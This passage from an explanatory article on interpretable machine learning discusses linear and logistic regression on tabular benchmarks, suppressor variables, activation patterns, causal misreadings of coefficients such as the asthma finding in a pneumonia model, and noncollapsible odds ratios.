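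A model does that badly only if it is confident and wrong fairly often. Logistic regression with 11 classes needs a coefficient for each feature in each class, which makes about 1,500 coefficients for about 800 training examples, and having too many coefficients commonly causes overconfidence. The test cases also came from groups that were not in the training data, which probably made the results worse.

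Neither benchmark provides much evidence about datasets with more features than examples. BeyondArena includes six, all from biology or medicine, with between 171 and 571 examples and up to 22,215 columns. All six have fewer than the 500 training examples that TabArena requires. Six datasets are too few for a reliable ranking, since one of two equally good models would win on at least five of the six about 22% of the time by chance.

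The benchmarks also provide no conclusive evidence about raw images or sound. TabArena excludes data from images and other non-tabular sources, and BeyondArena excludes such data when specialised models are clearly better.

### How linear models compare with other interpretable models

Someone who needs a readable model may care more about how linear regression compares with other readable models than about how it compares with a foundation model. Billa and colleagues compared readable models on 216 datasets from the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, using nine methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 two-class datasets.

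Four of the nine regression methods were linear or close to it: ordinary linear regression, the lasso, a generalised linear model, and a lasso that could also use powers and products of features. The others included decision trees, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. The researchers left out synthetic datasets because many of them come from exact physics equations and would have favoured methods that can recover a formula. The study involved more than 700,000 training runs.

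In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression clearly ranked at the top, and the linear models ranked near the bottom. In classification, the ranking depended heavily on the dataset, and logistic regression was often competitive.

Billa and colleagues then tried to use properties of a dataset, such as its size, number of features and linearity, to predict which of two methods would perform better on it. They could do this reliably for regression but not for classification, so a practitioner with a classification problem has little choice but to try several methods.

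For regression, the properties that mattered fit the distinction between approximation and estimation error. Nonlinearity hurt the linear models. A large absolute number of features hurt them less than it hurt several of the more flexible interpretable methods. This makes sense because each additional feature adds only one coefficient to a linear model, while an additive model has to estimate a whole curve and symbolic regression has many more possible formulas to search.

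The study has no black-box models, so it cannot show how much accuracy a user gives up by insisting on an interpretable one. It did find that methods that explicitly search for a small model, or that capture complicated curves, often took much longer to train than the standard baselines.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability?

Restricting a model to a weighted sum can never lower its approximation error, so in that sense there has to be a trade-off. But the restriction can lower estimation error by more than it raises approximation error, and how often it does is an empirical question.

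In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared additive models with black-box models on twenty tabular datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for such data. Billa and colleagues consider this strong evidence but note that the comparison leaves out interpretable methods other than additive models.

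TabArena allows a partial check because it includes EBMs. The table shows each model's improvability, where lower is better, and uses the averaged version of the first three models.

| Model | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Linear baseline | 38.7% | 32.1% |
| EBM | 16.4% | 22.1% |
| LightGBM | 10.6% | 19.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2.8% | 9.2% |

In both columns, EBMs close about four fifths of the gap between the linear baseline and LightGBM. This supports Kruschel and colleagues. Most of what boosted trees gain over a weighted sum is available from curves for single features and selected pairs of features, which a person can plot and inspect. In classification, the remaining gap is small.

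But the black boxes have improved since then. TabPFN-3.5, which appeared in September 2026, is further ahead of LightGBM than LightGBM is ahead of EBMs. A finding that additive models match black boxes is always relative to the black boxes available at the time, and it would be harder to defend against the current leaders. (It could become easier again if someone finds better interpretable models.)

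### Rudin's argument from many good models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) gives a more general reason to doubt the trade-off. A dataset usually allows a large set of models with nearly the same accuracy, often called the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model.

Linear regression shows how large this set can be. Take a model fitted to n examples with p features. If we remove one feature and refit, the residual sum of squares rises by exactly t²S², where t is the feature's coefficient divided by its standard error and S² is RSS/(n − p − 1). Suppose we are willing to accept a 1% increase. Then we can drop any single feature for which

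t² < 0.01 × (n − p − 1)

With 20 features and 1,000 examples, we can drop a feature whose coefficient is up to 3.1 standard errors from zero and lose little accuracy. With 100,000 examples, the limit is 31.6 standard errors. So a feature can have an effect that is certainly real but barely changes accuracy, and dropping any one such feature gives another model nearly as good as the best one.

Noise also makes the set larger. A 1% increase in the best model's error equals 0.05% of the outcome's variance if that model explains 95% of the variance, but 0.8% if it explains 20%. When the outcome is noisy, a simpler model can therefore explain noticeably less of the variance and still belong to the set. Decisions about loans, bail and parole depend on outcomes that are hard to predict, so Rudin's argument is strongest in the areas where people most want interpretable models.

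The benchmarks probably understate how often a simple model does about as well as a complex one. BeyondArena excludes datasets on which every untuned model gets the same score, which are the ones where a simple model loses no accuracy. Elo ratings also count an AUC advantage of 0.001 as a full win, though for many purposes a bank might regard even the 0.005 difference on the credit card data as a tie.

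Still, having many good models makes it likely, but not certain, that one of them is simple. On the customer data, logistic regression has an AUC 0.10 lower than CatBoost's, which is too large a gap to call a near-tie. Rudin could fairly reply that a simple model doesn't have to be linear, and that an additive model or a small tree might do better, but someone would have to find that model and test it.

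The size of the gap varies across the earlier examples. In the crime data, a model using four well-chosen features did almost as well as one using all 100, but in the asthma study, the readable equation was far less accurate than the neural network.

### Images, audio and language

Critics usually reply that Rudin's argument fails for images, audio and language. On CIFAR-10, recent networks are more than twice as accurate as the linear model on raw pixels, and no known human-readable formula with individual pixels as inputs comes close to their accuracy. The same is true of formulas with individual sound samples as inputs.

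The set of good image classifiers is enormous, because two networks that start training from different random numbers end up with different weights and about the same accuracy. But as far as anyone knows, none of them can be understood in terms of pixels. Rudin's argument depends on the set containing models of different kinds, which a large number of models does not guarantee.

The size of the accuracy gap depends on the task as well as the type of data. In language, for example, word counts work well for sorting film reviews but very poorly for translation, which depends on word order.

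Rudin's claim about simple models applied mainly to structured data with meaningful features. For images, Rudin recommends neural networks designed to be interpretable, such as ones that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. Such a network may be accurate, and a person can check whether the comparisons make sense. But it isn't interpretable in the way a linear model is, because nobody can reproduce its prediction by multiplying a few numbers and adding them up.

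## What the sign and size of a coefficient mean

A coefficient is how much a linear model's score (the prediction in linear regression, or the log-odds in logistic regression) changes when its feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. This follows from the model's equation, so it holds even if the model predicts badly.

Sometimes the other terms cannot stay the same. Age cannot rise while age squared stays fixed, so neither coefficient means much without the other. In the penguin model, the chinstrap coefficient of −8.0 is the predicted difference in bill length between chinstraps and Adelies at a flipper length of zero, because the model also contains the product of flipper length and species. At a flipper length of 190 mm, the model predicts a bill 9.1 mm longer for a chinstrap than for an Adelie. Subtracting 190 from every flipper length before fitting would have made the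 coefficient +9.1 without changing any predictions.

A change in the score is also easy to mistake for a change in the outcome. *Comments on Interpreting Regression Statistics*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package, advises reading a coefficient from observational data as an expected difference between two cases that match on every other feature. The researchers did not change the feature in any case, so the data do not record what happens when it changes.

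### Units and standardised coefficients

The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its feature. The flipper coefficient is 0.13 per millimetre, which is the same as 1.3 per centimetre or 130 per metre, and the predictions don't change with the unit. In the diabetes model for the Pima women, the coefficient for a previous pregnancy (−0.468) is about twelve times the size of the one for blood pressure (0.040 per millimetre of mercury), so a difference of 12 millimetres of mercury, which is common, changes the log-odds by about as much as a previous pregnancy does.

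The usual remedy is to standardise, which means measuring each variable in standard deviations. For linear regression, the standardised coefficient is

βⱼ × sd(xⱼ) / sd(y)

It gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for a rise of one standard deviation in the feature. (In logistic regression, people often rescale only the features.)

Standardising removes the units, but it makes the coefficient depend on how much the feature varies in the sample. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 12 millimetres of mercury, a coefficient of 0.040 per millimetre becomes 0.48. In a clinic where the standard deviation is 6, it becomes 0.24, even though the unstandardised coefficient is the same. SAS points out that in an experiment, the researcher can make a standardised coefficient large by testing a wide range of values.

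Standardizing features can make a rare condition's coefficient smaller than a common condition's, even if it was originally larger. Suppose 1% of patients have a condition with a coefficient of 2, while half have another condition with a coefficient of 0.5. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation gives 0.20 for the rare condition and 0.25 for the common one. The common condition accounts for more of the variation between patients, but a patient with the rare one would care more about the original coefficient of 2. SAS suggests other scales for some purposes, such as the full range over which a factory can adjust a setting, or the cost of adjusting it.

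None of these scales changes the sign of a coefficient, and none of them removes the effects of correlation between features.

### How a sign can reverse

Take two entrance tests, with a student's later grade as the outcome. The test scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the grade. Both tests, taken alone, predict better grades. With r₁ and r₂ for the correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ for the correlation between the features, the standardised least-squares coefficients are

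β₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) = (0.6 − 0.45) / 0.19 ≈ 0.79

β₂ = (r₂ − r₁₂r₁) / (1 − r₁₂²) = (0.5 − 0.54) / 0.19 ≈ −0.21

The second test gets a negative coefficient because the first test already accounts for most of what the second measures. The best guess at a student's second score, given the first, is 0.9x₁. The remainder, x₂ − 0.9x₁, has a covariance of 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.04 with the grade. So among students with the same first score, those with higher second scores get slightly lower grades on average. The negative coefficient describes this comparison and does not mean that students who do well on the second test tend to get poor grades.

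The comparison is also unusual. Among students with the same first score, the second score has a standard deviation of only √0.19, or about 0.44, so a difference of one unit is more than two standard deviations.

These reversals can surprise statisticians too. In *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?* (2022), Allison, a sociologist and statistics teacher, recalls telling a colleague that adding a feature could not strengthen another feature's coefficient if all three correlations were positive. This was wrong. If two features have correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 with the outcome and 0.6 with each other, their standardized coefficients are 0.44 and −0.06. The second coefficient turns negative whenever that feature's correlation with the outcome is smaller than the product of the other two correlations. A reversal therefore requires only that one feature predicts the outcome clearly better than the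 other and that the two features are strongly correlated.

If the second test's correlation with the grade were exactly 0.54, its coefficient would be zero, so a zero coefficient does not show that a feature is unrelated to the outcome. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) warns of this problem for researchers looking for risk factors, and shows that importance scores from random forests and neural networks can also miss features that are highly correlated with the outcome.

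### Why different coefficients can predict almost equally well

The exact coefficients in the test example matter surprisingly little for prediction. The table shows the R² that different pairs of coefficients would reach.

| Coefficients | First test | Second test | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.368 |
| More extreme | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.358 |
| First test only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.360 |
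| Ridge, λ = 0.2n | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.343 |

The second coefficient ranges from −0.45 to 0.10, while R² changes by only 0.025. A moderate ridge penalty makes the sign positive. Someone reading the ridge model could therefore draw the opposite conclusion about the second test from someone reading the least-squares model, although the models make similar predictions for most students.

Raising one of the least-squares coefficients by δ and lowering the other by δ reduces R² by only 2δ²(1 − r₁₂), where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores, because the scores tend to rise and fall together. With δ = 0.5, R² falls by 0.05 when the correlation is 0.9 and by 0.005 when it is 0.99.

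For the same reason, the coefficients vary a lot between samples. With 100 students, the second coefficient has a standard error of about 0.19 and would be positive in roughly 13% of samples. SAS notes that replacing two correlated features with their sum and difference doesn't change the fit. Here the sum of the scores has a coefficient of 0.29 (standard error 0.04), and the difference has a coefficient of 0.50 (standard error 0.18). The data determine the effect of doing well on both tests fairly precisely, but contain little information about the effect of doing better on one than the other.

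This can happen in high-dimensional data even if no two features are close duplicates, because some weighted sum of many features may hardly vary. It can happen whether p is large in absolute number or relative to n.

Correlated features also make it hard to divide the explained variance among individual features. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* discusses health studies that put several indicators of social position, such as education and income, into one model. If each coefficient represents only the unique part of its indicator, no coefficient represents what the indicators share, which may be the core of social position. In the test example, removing the first test lowers R² by 0.118 and removing the second lowers it by 0.008, so about two thirds of the explained variance can't be assigned to either test alone.

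### Suppressor variables

A feature can even get a large coefficient without being related to the outcome at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example. One sensor records a brain signal s plus interference d from the heartbeat. A second sensor records only the heartbeat. The aim is to recover the brain signal, which is independent of the heartbeat:

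x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, y = s

Subtracting the second sensor from the first gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so weights of 1 and −1 predict the outcome perfectly. No other weights do. With weights w₁ and w₂, the average squared error is

(w₁ − 1)² Var(s) + (w₁ + w₂)² Var(d)

which is zero only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The two weights have the same size, but the second sensor contains no information about the brain signal. A feature like x₂ is a suppressor variable. It improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

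Suppose s has a variance of 1 and d a variance of 4. The first sensor alone explains 20% of the variance in y and the second alone explains none, but together they explain all of it. With r₂ = 0, the formula from the test example gives standardised coefficients of 2.24 and −2.00. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* calls this case classical suppression.

A suppressor can have a larger weight than the feature that carries the signal. If the second sensor recorded the heartbeat at half strength, its weight would be −2. Haufe and colleagues also describe a two-class task, such as imagined movements of the left and right hand. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has almost none (0.04 in their sample). The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the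 class.

A suppressor can also be a trait of the patient, such as sex, rather than instrument noise. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. Suppose the normal level is 10 in women and 14 in men, and the disease adds 3. A good score is then the marker level, minus 4 if the patient is a man. A doctor who saw the coefficient of −4 for being male might conclude that men are at lower risk, but it only corrects for their higher normal level.

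### Activation patterns

To find out which features carry the signal, Haufe and colleagues turn the model around. The original model computes an output from the features, ŝ = w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ. They instead describe each feature in terms of the output:

xⱼ = aⱼŝ + εⱼ

Here aⱼ is a number to be found and εⱼ is the part of the feature that is uncorrelated with the output. To keep the formulas short, let every variable average zero. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) = aⱼ Var(ŝ), because εⱼ contributes nothing. Therefore

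aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

The numbers a₁ to aₚ form the activation pattern. (Some papers leave out the division by Var(ŝ), which only rescales the whole pattern.) In matrix form, the covariances are Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and w is the list of weights. In the heartbeat example, with variances of 1 and 4, x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. This gives

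- first sensor: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
- second sensor: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

Since the output has a variance of 1, the pattern is (1, 0). The second sensor's entry in the pattern is zero because the output is s, which is independent of d.

For the entrance tests, the covariances with the output are 0.6 and 0.5, so the negative sign disappears. These are also the correlations with the grade that we started from. Haufe and colleagues show that for least squares, the pattern is always proportional to the covariance of each feature with the outcome, which can be calculated without fitting a model. With penalties or logistic regression, this proportionality can fail, and the pattern then depends on what the model learned.

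The paper tests the method on simulated recordings from 64 channels arranged in a square. Each of 100 datasets had 1,000 examples, and the signal made up only 10% of the mixture. The researchers fitted logistic regressions and scored how closely the weights and the patterns matched the true layout of the signal, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Logistic regression | Match of weights | Match of activation pattern |
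|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Lasso penalty | 0.65 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.76 | 0.96–0.99 |

The weights were large in one corner that contained interference but no signal, consistently enough to pass a significance test. The lasso did not solve the problem, because a sparse model still needs the suppressors to be accurate. The weights also varied much more across datasets than the patterns did.

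This simulation contained strong interference by design, so it does not show how often suppressors matter in practice. Real recordings of brain waves provide some further support. A single electrical source in the brain should produce a smooth pattern across the scalp. For five components of one recording, the pattern expected from a single source had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the activation patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights.

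The method also has limits. If the model recovers the signal poorly, leftover noise shows up in the pattern. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will include channels that record only the other.

### Does the model use a suppressor?

Researchers disagree about whether x₂ should count as important in an explanation of the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that it should not, for most of the purposes people have in mind. They propose that a method should identify a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. The weights of linear models fail this test, as do many popular methods for explaining neural networks. Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" x₂, since the output in the heartbeat example is independent of x₂.

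On another view, an explanation should describe the model. Vowels agrees that explanation methods can interrogate a model but cannot reliably reveal anything about the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise defines a faithful explanation as one that reports what the model does. By that standard, x₂ matters to the model. If we set its weight to zero and leave the other weight at 1, the average squared error rises from 0 to 4, while a model that always predicted the average would have an error of only 1.

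The two sides agree on the mathematics. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that tests based on removing or shuffling a feature assign importance to suppressors, and that activation patterns assign them none. They also distinguish features that influence a model from features related to the outcome, and place x₂ only in the first group.

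Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "changing x₂". One is editing the second sensor's reading in the data file while leaving the first alone, which lowers the output by one for every unit added. A coefficient measures the effect of only this kind of change. The other is a change in the heartbeat. If it gets stronger, both readings rise and the output stays the same.

| Question about the second sensor | Answer |
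|---|---|
| How much does the output change if we edit only this reading? | −1 per unit |
| How well can a linear model predict without this sensor? | R² falls from 1 to 0.2 |
| Do its readings rise or fall with the output? | No, the activation pattern is 0 |
| Does a stronger heartbeat change the output? | No |

An engineer who wants to save money by removing a sensor needs the second answer. A surgeon who wants to know which tissue produces the signal has more use for the third. (It would still not show what happens if the surgeon removes that tissue.)

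The distinction also matters for fairness, because a nonzero coefficient for sex could mean that a hiring model favours one sex, or that it corrects another feature for a difference unrelated to job performance. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a regulator cannot tell which is true from the coefficient alone. Deleting the feature could make the model less fair. In the disease example, a model that kept the marker's weight but lost the correction would score every healthy man four points higher than a healthy woman.

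Relying on a suppressor is not necessarily a weakness either. *Feature salience* (2026) contrasts it with shortcut learning, in which a model depends on a cue that happens to accompany the outcome in the training data. In that study, networks trained on images whose watermarks were unrelated to the class did equally well on images without watermarks. The heartbeat model would also stay accurate if the heartbeat disappeared, because both interference terms would be zero, but it would fail if the second sensor broke while the heartbeat continued.

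One weakness of the proposed test for importance is that neither switch in the hallway light example would count as important, although the two together determine whether the light is on. In a similar example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give credit to two features that matter only in combination, and withhold it only from the suppressor. This seems more sensible, but it means that a single feature's association with the outcome cannot be the only criterion.

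A coefficient is a good explanation of how the model computes its score but a poor description of how a feature relates to the outcome. The reverse is true of an activation pattern. People who publish either one would avoid much confusion by stating which of the two it shows.

### Why neither reading is causal

A model that predicts lung cancer from whether people carry a lighter will have a positive coefficient, because smokers carry lighters and smoking causes cancer. Smoking is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the feature and the outcome, so taking away people's lighters would not prevent cancer. The activation pattern doesn't reveal the confounding, because carrying a lighter does go with higher predicted risk. Adding smoking to the model should bring the lighter's coefficient close to zero, but this works only for confounders that someone has thought of and measured.

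Even a complete description of the data may not determine what causes what. Let x₁ be a person's income, x₂ their spending and y their saving. Then y = x₁ − x₂ by definition, so the weights are again 1 and −1. If saving and spending happen to be independent across people, these three columns can have exactly the same distribution as those in the heartbeat example. But spending affects saving, since someone who spends $100 less on the same income saves $100 more, while tampering with the second sensor does nothing to the brain. The coefficient of −1 is therefore the causal effect of spending on saving, but not of the sensor on the brain. The activation pattern of zero is correct about the sensor but misleading about spending, because it suggests that spending has no effect on saving.

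*Simpson's Paradox is suppression* analyses a similar example, a classic one by the statistician Edward Simpson, in which half the patients die with or without treatment. Among men, 38% of treated and 43% of untreated patients die, and among women, 56% and 60% do. Women are at higher risk and make up a larger share of the treated group than of the untreated group, so the difference disappears when the sexes are combined. The treatment has no correlation with death, but it gets a nonzero coefficient once sex is in the model, and this coefficient may be closer to its true effect.

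Coefficients most clearly have a causal meaning in experiments. If researchers set the features independently of one another and take the usual precautions, such as using placebos, SAS accepts that a change in a feature causes the estimated change in the outcome.

Researchers using observational data sometimes choose which features to adjust for so that one feature's coefficient estimates its causal effect. Readers then often treat the other coefficients as causal effects too. Westreich and Greenland named this error the Table 2 fallacy in 2013, because medical papers often print these coefficients in their second table. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that the model adjusts every feature for the same set of other features, but estimating each feature's effect may require a different set.

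Suppose smoking raises blood pressure by 5 units, each unit of blood pressure raises a measure of artery damage by 0.04, and smoking also raises that measure directly by 0.3. A regression with both features gives coefficients of 0.04 for blood pressure and 0.3 for smoking. The 0.04 is the full effect of blood pressure, because the model adjusts for smoking, which is a confounder. The 0.3 is only part of the effect of smoking, because the model holds blood pressure fixed and so leaves out the effect through blood pressure, which is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. A regression without blood pressure would estimate the total effect of smoking, 0.5.

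The error can also go the other way. Suppose an unmeasured gene raises both blood pressure and artery damage. If we compare a smoker and a non-smoker with the same blood pressure, the non-smoker is more likely to have the gene, because something other than smoking must have raised their blood pressure. This makes smoking look less harmful than it is. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that the coefficients of confounders can be biased in this way.

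*Reflection on modern methods* concludes that estimating the effect of a different feature generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, goes further, saying that the model's other coefficients are not worth reporting. That is reasonable advice for a study of one cause, but other people need all of a prediction model's coefficients to calculate its predictions.

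### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

A model can be accurate and still be dangerous to act on. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home.

One of the models, which consisted of readable rules, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, their risk was lower "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home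 would have withheld the care that produced the pattern.

The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, with a negative coefficient for asthma. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks were much more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression because, although they could have corrected a network for asthma, they had no good way to find other patterns of this kind in it.

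Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise interactions to data on 14,199 of these patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got faster or more intensive care. Predicted risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Doctors probably did not order the test for people who looked healthy, so ordering fewer tests would not prevent deaths.

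All of these coefficients and curves described the data correctly. Caruana (2022) considers the original model correct for an insurer, who needs to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get. It needs repair only if doctors use it to choose that care. Asthma is associated with lower mortality in the data, so it isn't a suppressor, and an activation pattern would also have shown it as protective.

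A reader can repair the logistic regression by setting the asthma coefficient to zero or a positive number, as Caruana and colleagues suggest. But the reader cannot estimate the right number from the data, because few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment. Deleting the asthma feature and refitting the model is riskier, because related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease could take over part of its effect.

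The repair depended on someone knowing how hospitals treat asthma. A surprising sign is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the coefficient is wrong. If a doctor applied the same repair to the disease marker by setting the coefficient for men to zero, the model would start to misclassify healthy men as sick.

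## Why logistic coefficients are hard to turn into probabilities

The asthma coefficient in the pneumonia model was a change in log-odds, but a doctor deciding whom to admit wants to know the change in the probability of death. That change differs between patients because it depends on their starting risk, which depends on every other feature in the model.

### One odds ratio, many changes in risk

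*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob, whose predicted risks are 0.10 and 0.25. If a feature with a coefficient of 1.61 rises by one unit, each person's odds are multiplied by exp(1.61), or about 5. Alice's odds rise from 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 to 0.556, which is a probability of 0.556/1.556 = 0.357. The same steps take Bob from 0.25 to 0.625. If the model labels everyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk, Bob changes category and Alice does not, although the coefficient is the same for both.

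Here is the effect of an odds ratio of 5 at other starting points:

| Starting risk | New risk | Increase in percentage points | New risk ÷ starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.357 | 25.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.833 | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.978 | 7.8 | 1.1 |

People often read an odds ratio of 5 as "five times as likely", which is roughly right only for rare events. Norton and Dowd write in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models* that odds ratios and risk ratios diverge significantly once the starting risk exceeds about 10%. With an odds ratio of 5, the gap is already wide at 10%, because the new risk is only 3.6 times as high.

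For small changes in a feature, the probability changes by about β × p × (1 − p) per unit, where p is the current probability. In the diabetes model, the blood pressure coefficient is 0.040, so one extra millimetre of mercury adds about 1 percentage point for a woman whose risk is 0.39 but only 0.2 points for a woman whose risk is 0.05. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, the slope is at most β/4. The approximation fails for big changes. For Alice, it gives an increase of 14 points instead of 26.

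In a model with a thousand features, readers must compute the whole weighted sum to find a person's starting risk before they can convert a single coefficient into a probability.

### Why leaving out an unrelated feature changes an odds ratio

In logistic regression, leaving out a feature that is uncorrelated with the others usually changes their coefficients, whereas in linear regression it does not, apart from sampling error.

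Suppose researchers test whether a drug causes a side effect. The patients belong to two equally large groups, and a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Both groups are therefore equally common among treated and untreated patients, and nothing confounds the comparison.

| Patients | Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 0.357 | 0.257 | 5 |
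| Group B | 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 5 |
| Everyone | 0.30 | 0.595 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

The odds ratio is 5 in each group but about 3.4 overall. A logistic regression would give the drug a coefficient of 1.61 if the group were also a feature, and 1.23 if the drug were the only feature. This difference would remain in a larger trial.

Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, trace the problem to the relationship between a person's risk without treatment and their risk with it. If x is the risk without the drug, an odds ratio of 5 makes the risk with the drug 5x/(1 + 4x). This curve is steep at first and then flattens. Suppose half the patients start at a risk of 0.10 and half at 0.50. Their average risk with the drug is 0.595. If every patient started at the average risk of 0.30 instead, the drug would raise it to 0.68.

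If the drug added a fixed amount to every risk, or multiplied every risk by a fixed factor, the relationship would be a straight line and the averages would agree. Differences and ratios of probabilities therefore don't have this problem. In the table, the overall difference of 0.295 is the average of 0.257 and 0.333, but the overall odds ratio of 3.4 can't be any average of the two groups' odds ratios, which are both 5. Statisticians therefore call the odds ratio noncollapsible. Daniel and colleagues regard this as a drawback that comes with keeping a model's predictions between 0 and 1, because its curve has to bend near those limits.

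The gap grows with the strength of the omitted feature. In an extreme example from the same paper, the odds ratio for treatment is 10 at every value of a second feature but only about 1.6 overall. The second feature predicts the outcome so strongly that most people are almost certain to have it or almost certain not to, so treatment changes their probability very little.

Both odds ratios in the drug trial are correct. The ratio of 5 applies to a patient who knows their group, while 3.4 compares the odds if everyone took the drug with the odds if nobody did. A model without the group feature also predicts correctly on average for patients whose group is unknown.

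### Comparing coefficients between models

The sociologist Carina Mood explains the same effect differently in her 2010 article *Logistic Regression*. In her account, each person has an unobserved propensity for the outcome, such as enthusiasm for going to university, and the outcome happens if the propensity is above zero. The propensity is a weighted sum of features plus an error. Its units can't be observed, so logistic regression fixes the variance of the error at π²/3, about 3.29, which sets the scale of the coefficients.

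If the model leaves out x₂, the influence of x₂ becomes part of the error. The error's variance has to remain 3.29, so the whole scale shrinks. When x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, the coefficient of x₁ becomes approximately

b₁ ≈ β₁ × √(3.29 / (3.29 + β₂² Var(x₂)))

Mood checked this with 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each, in which x₁ had a true coefficient of 1 and x₂ had a variance of 1. Without x₂ in the model, the average estimate for x₁ was 0.95, 0.84 and 0.61 when x₂ had a coefficient of 0.5, 1 and 2, respectively. The formula gives 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67, so it slightly understates the shrinkage.

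This matters for sparse models. Suppose 100 independent features each have a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 0.2, and a modeller keeps only ten of them. By the formula, the ten remaining coefficients fall to about 0.14, even without a penalty and with unlimited data. The smaller model therefore gives smaller odds ratios than the full one, although the features have the same effects on the outcome in both cases.

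The change of scale also undermines a common check for confounding, in which researchers add features to a model and see whether the coefficient of interest changes. Mood gives the example of regional differences in unemployment. If regions with high unemployment also have less educated workers, adding education should shrink the coefficient for region. But education also helps to predict unemployment, which expands the scale and makes the coefficient larger. The two effects may cancel, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that education has nothing to do with the regional gap. A coefficient that moves towards zero is still informative, because the change of scale can only push it away from zero.

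Coefficients are also hard to compare between populations. If school grades have a larger coefficient in one country than in another, grades may matter more in the first country, or unmeasured influences may matter less there. Norton and Dowd conclude that there is "no single odds ratio" for a feature, even within one dataset, and advise researchers not to compare odds ratios across models or studies.

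Maarten Buis argued for less caution in a 2015 talk answering Mood, also called *Logistic Regression*, with the subtitle "Why we often can do what we think we can do". There is a reasonable case for this view, since an odds ratio of 5 within each group correctly answers a clear question. Leaving out unrelated features also doesn't change a coefficient's sign or its size relative to the other coefficients in the same model. It is still a mistake to treat a change in the odds ratio from 3.4 to 5 as evidence of confounding.

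### Average marginal effects

One remedy is to report changes in probability. The average marginal effect of a feature is β × p × (1 − p), averaged over every person in the data. For a yes-or-no feature, the usual method is to predict each person's probability with the feature set to 1 and then to 0, and average the differences. In the drug trial, the average difference is 29.5 percentage points, whether or not the model includes the group.

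In a simulated example from Mood, adding an unrelated feature raises a coefficient from 0.626 to 1.005, but the average marginal effect only changes from 0.143 to 0.142. Norton and Dowd explain that when the coefficients scale up, the marginal effect rises for people with probabilities between about 0.18 and 0.82 and falls for everyone else, so the changes tend to cancel in the average.

The averaging is essential. Some software instead reports the marginal effect for one imaginary person with the average value of every feature. In the same example, that figure rises from 0.157 to 0.251.

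Average marginal effects also have drawbacks. No one in the drug trial has the average effect of 29.5 points, and that average would be a poor guide for a patient with a starting risk of 0.01. The average also depends on how common the outcome is. When Mood repeated the simulation with an outcome that occurs in 14% of cases instead of 50%, the coefficient in the full model stayed at 1.00, but the average marginal effect fell from 0.142 to 0.078.

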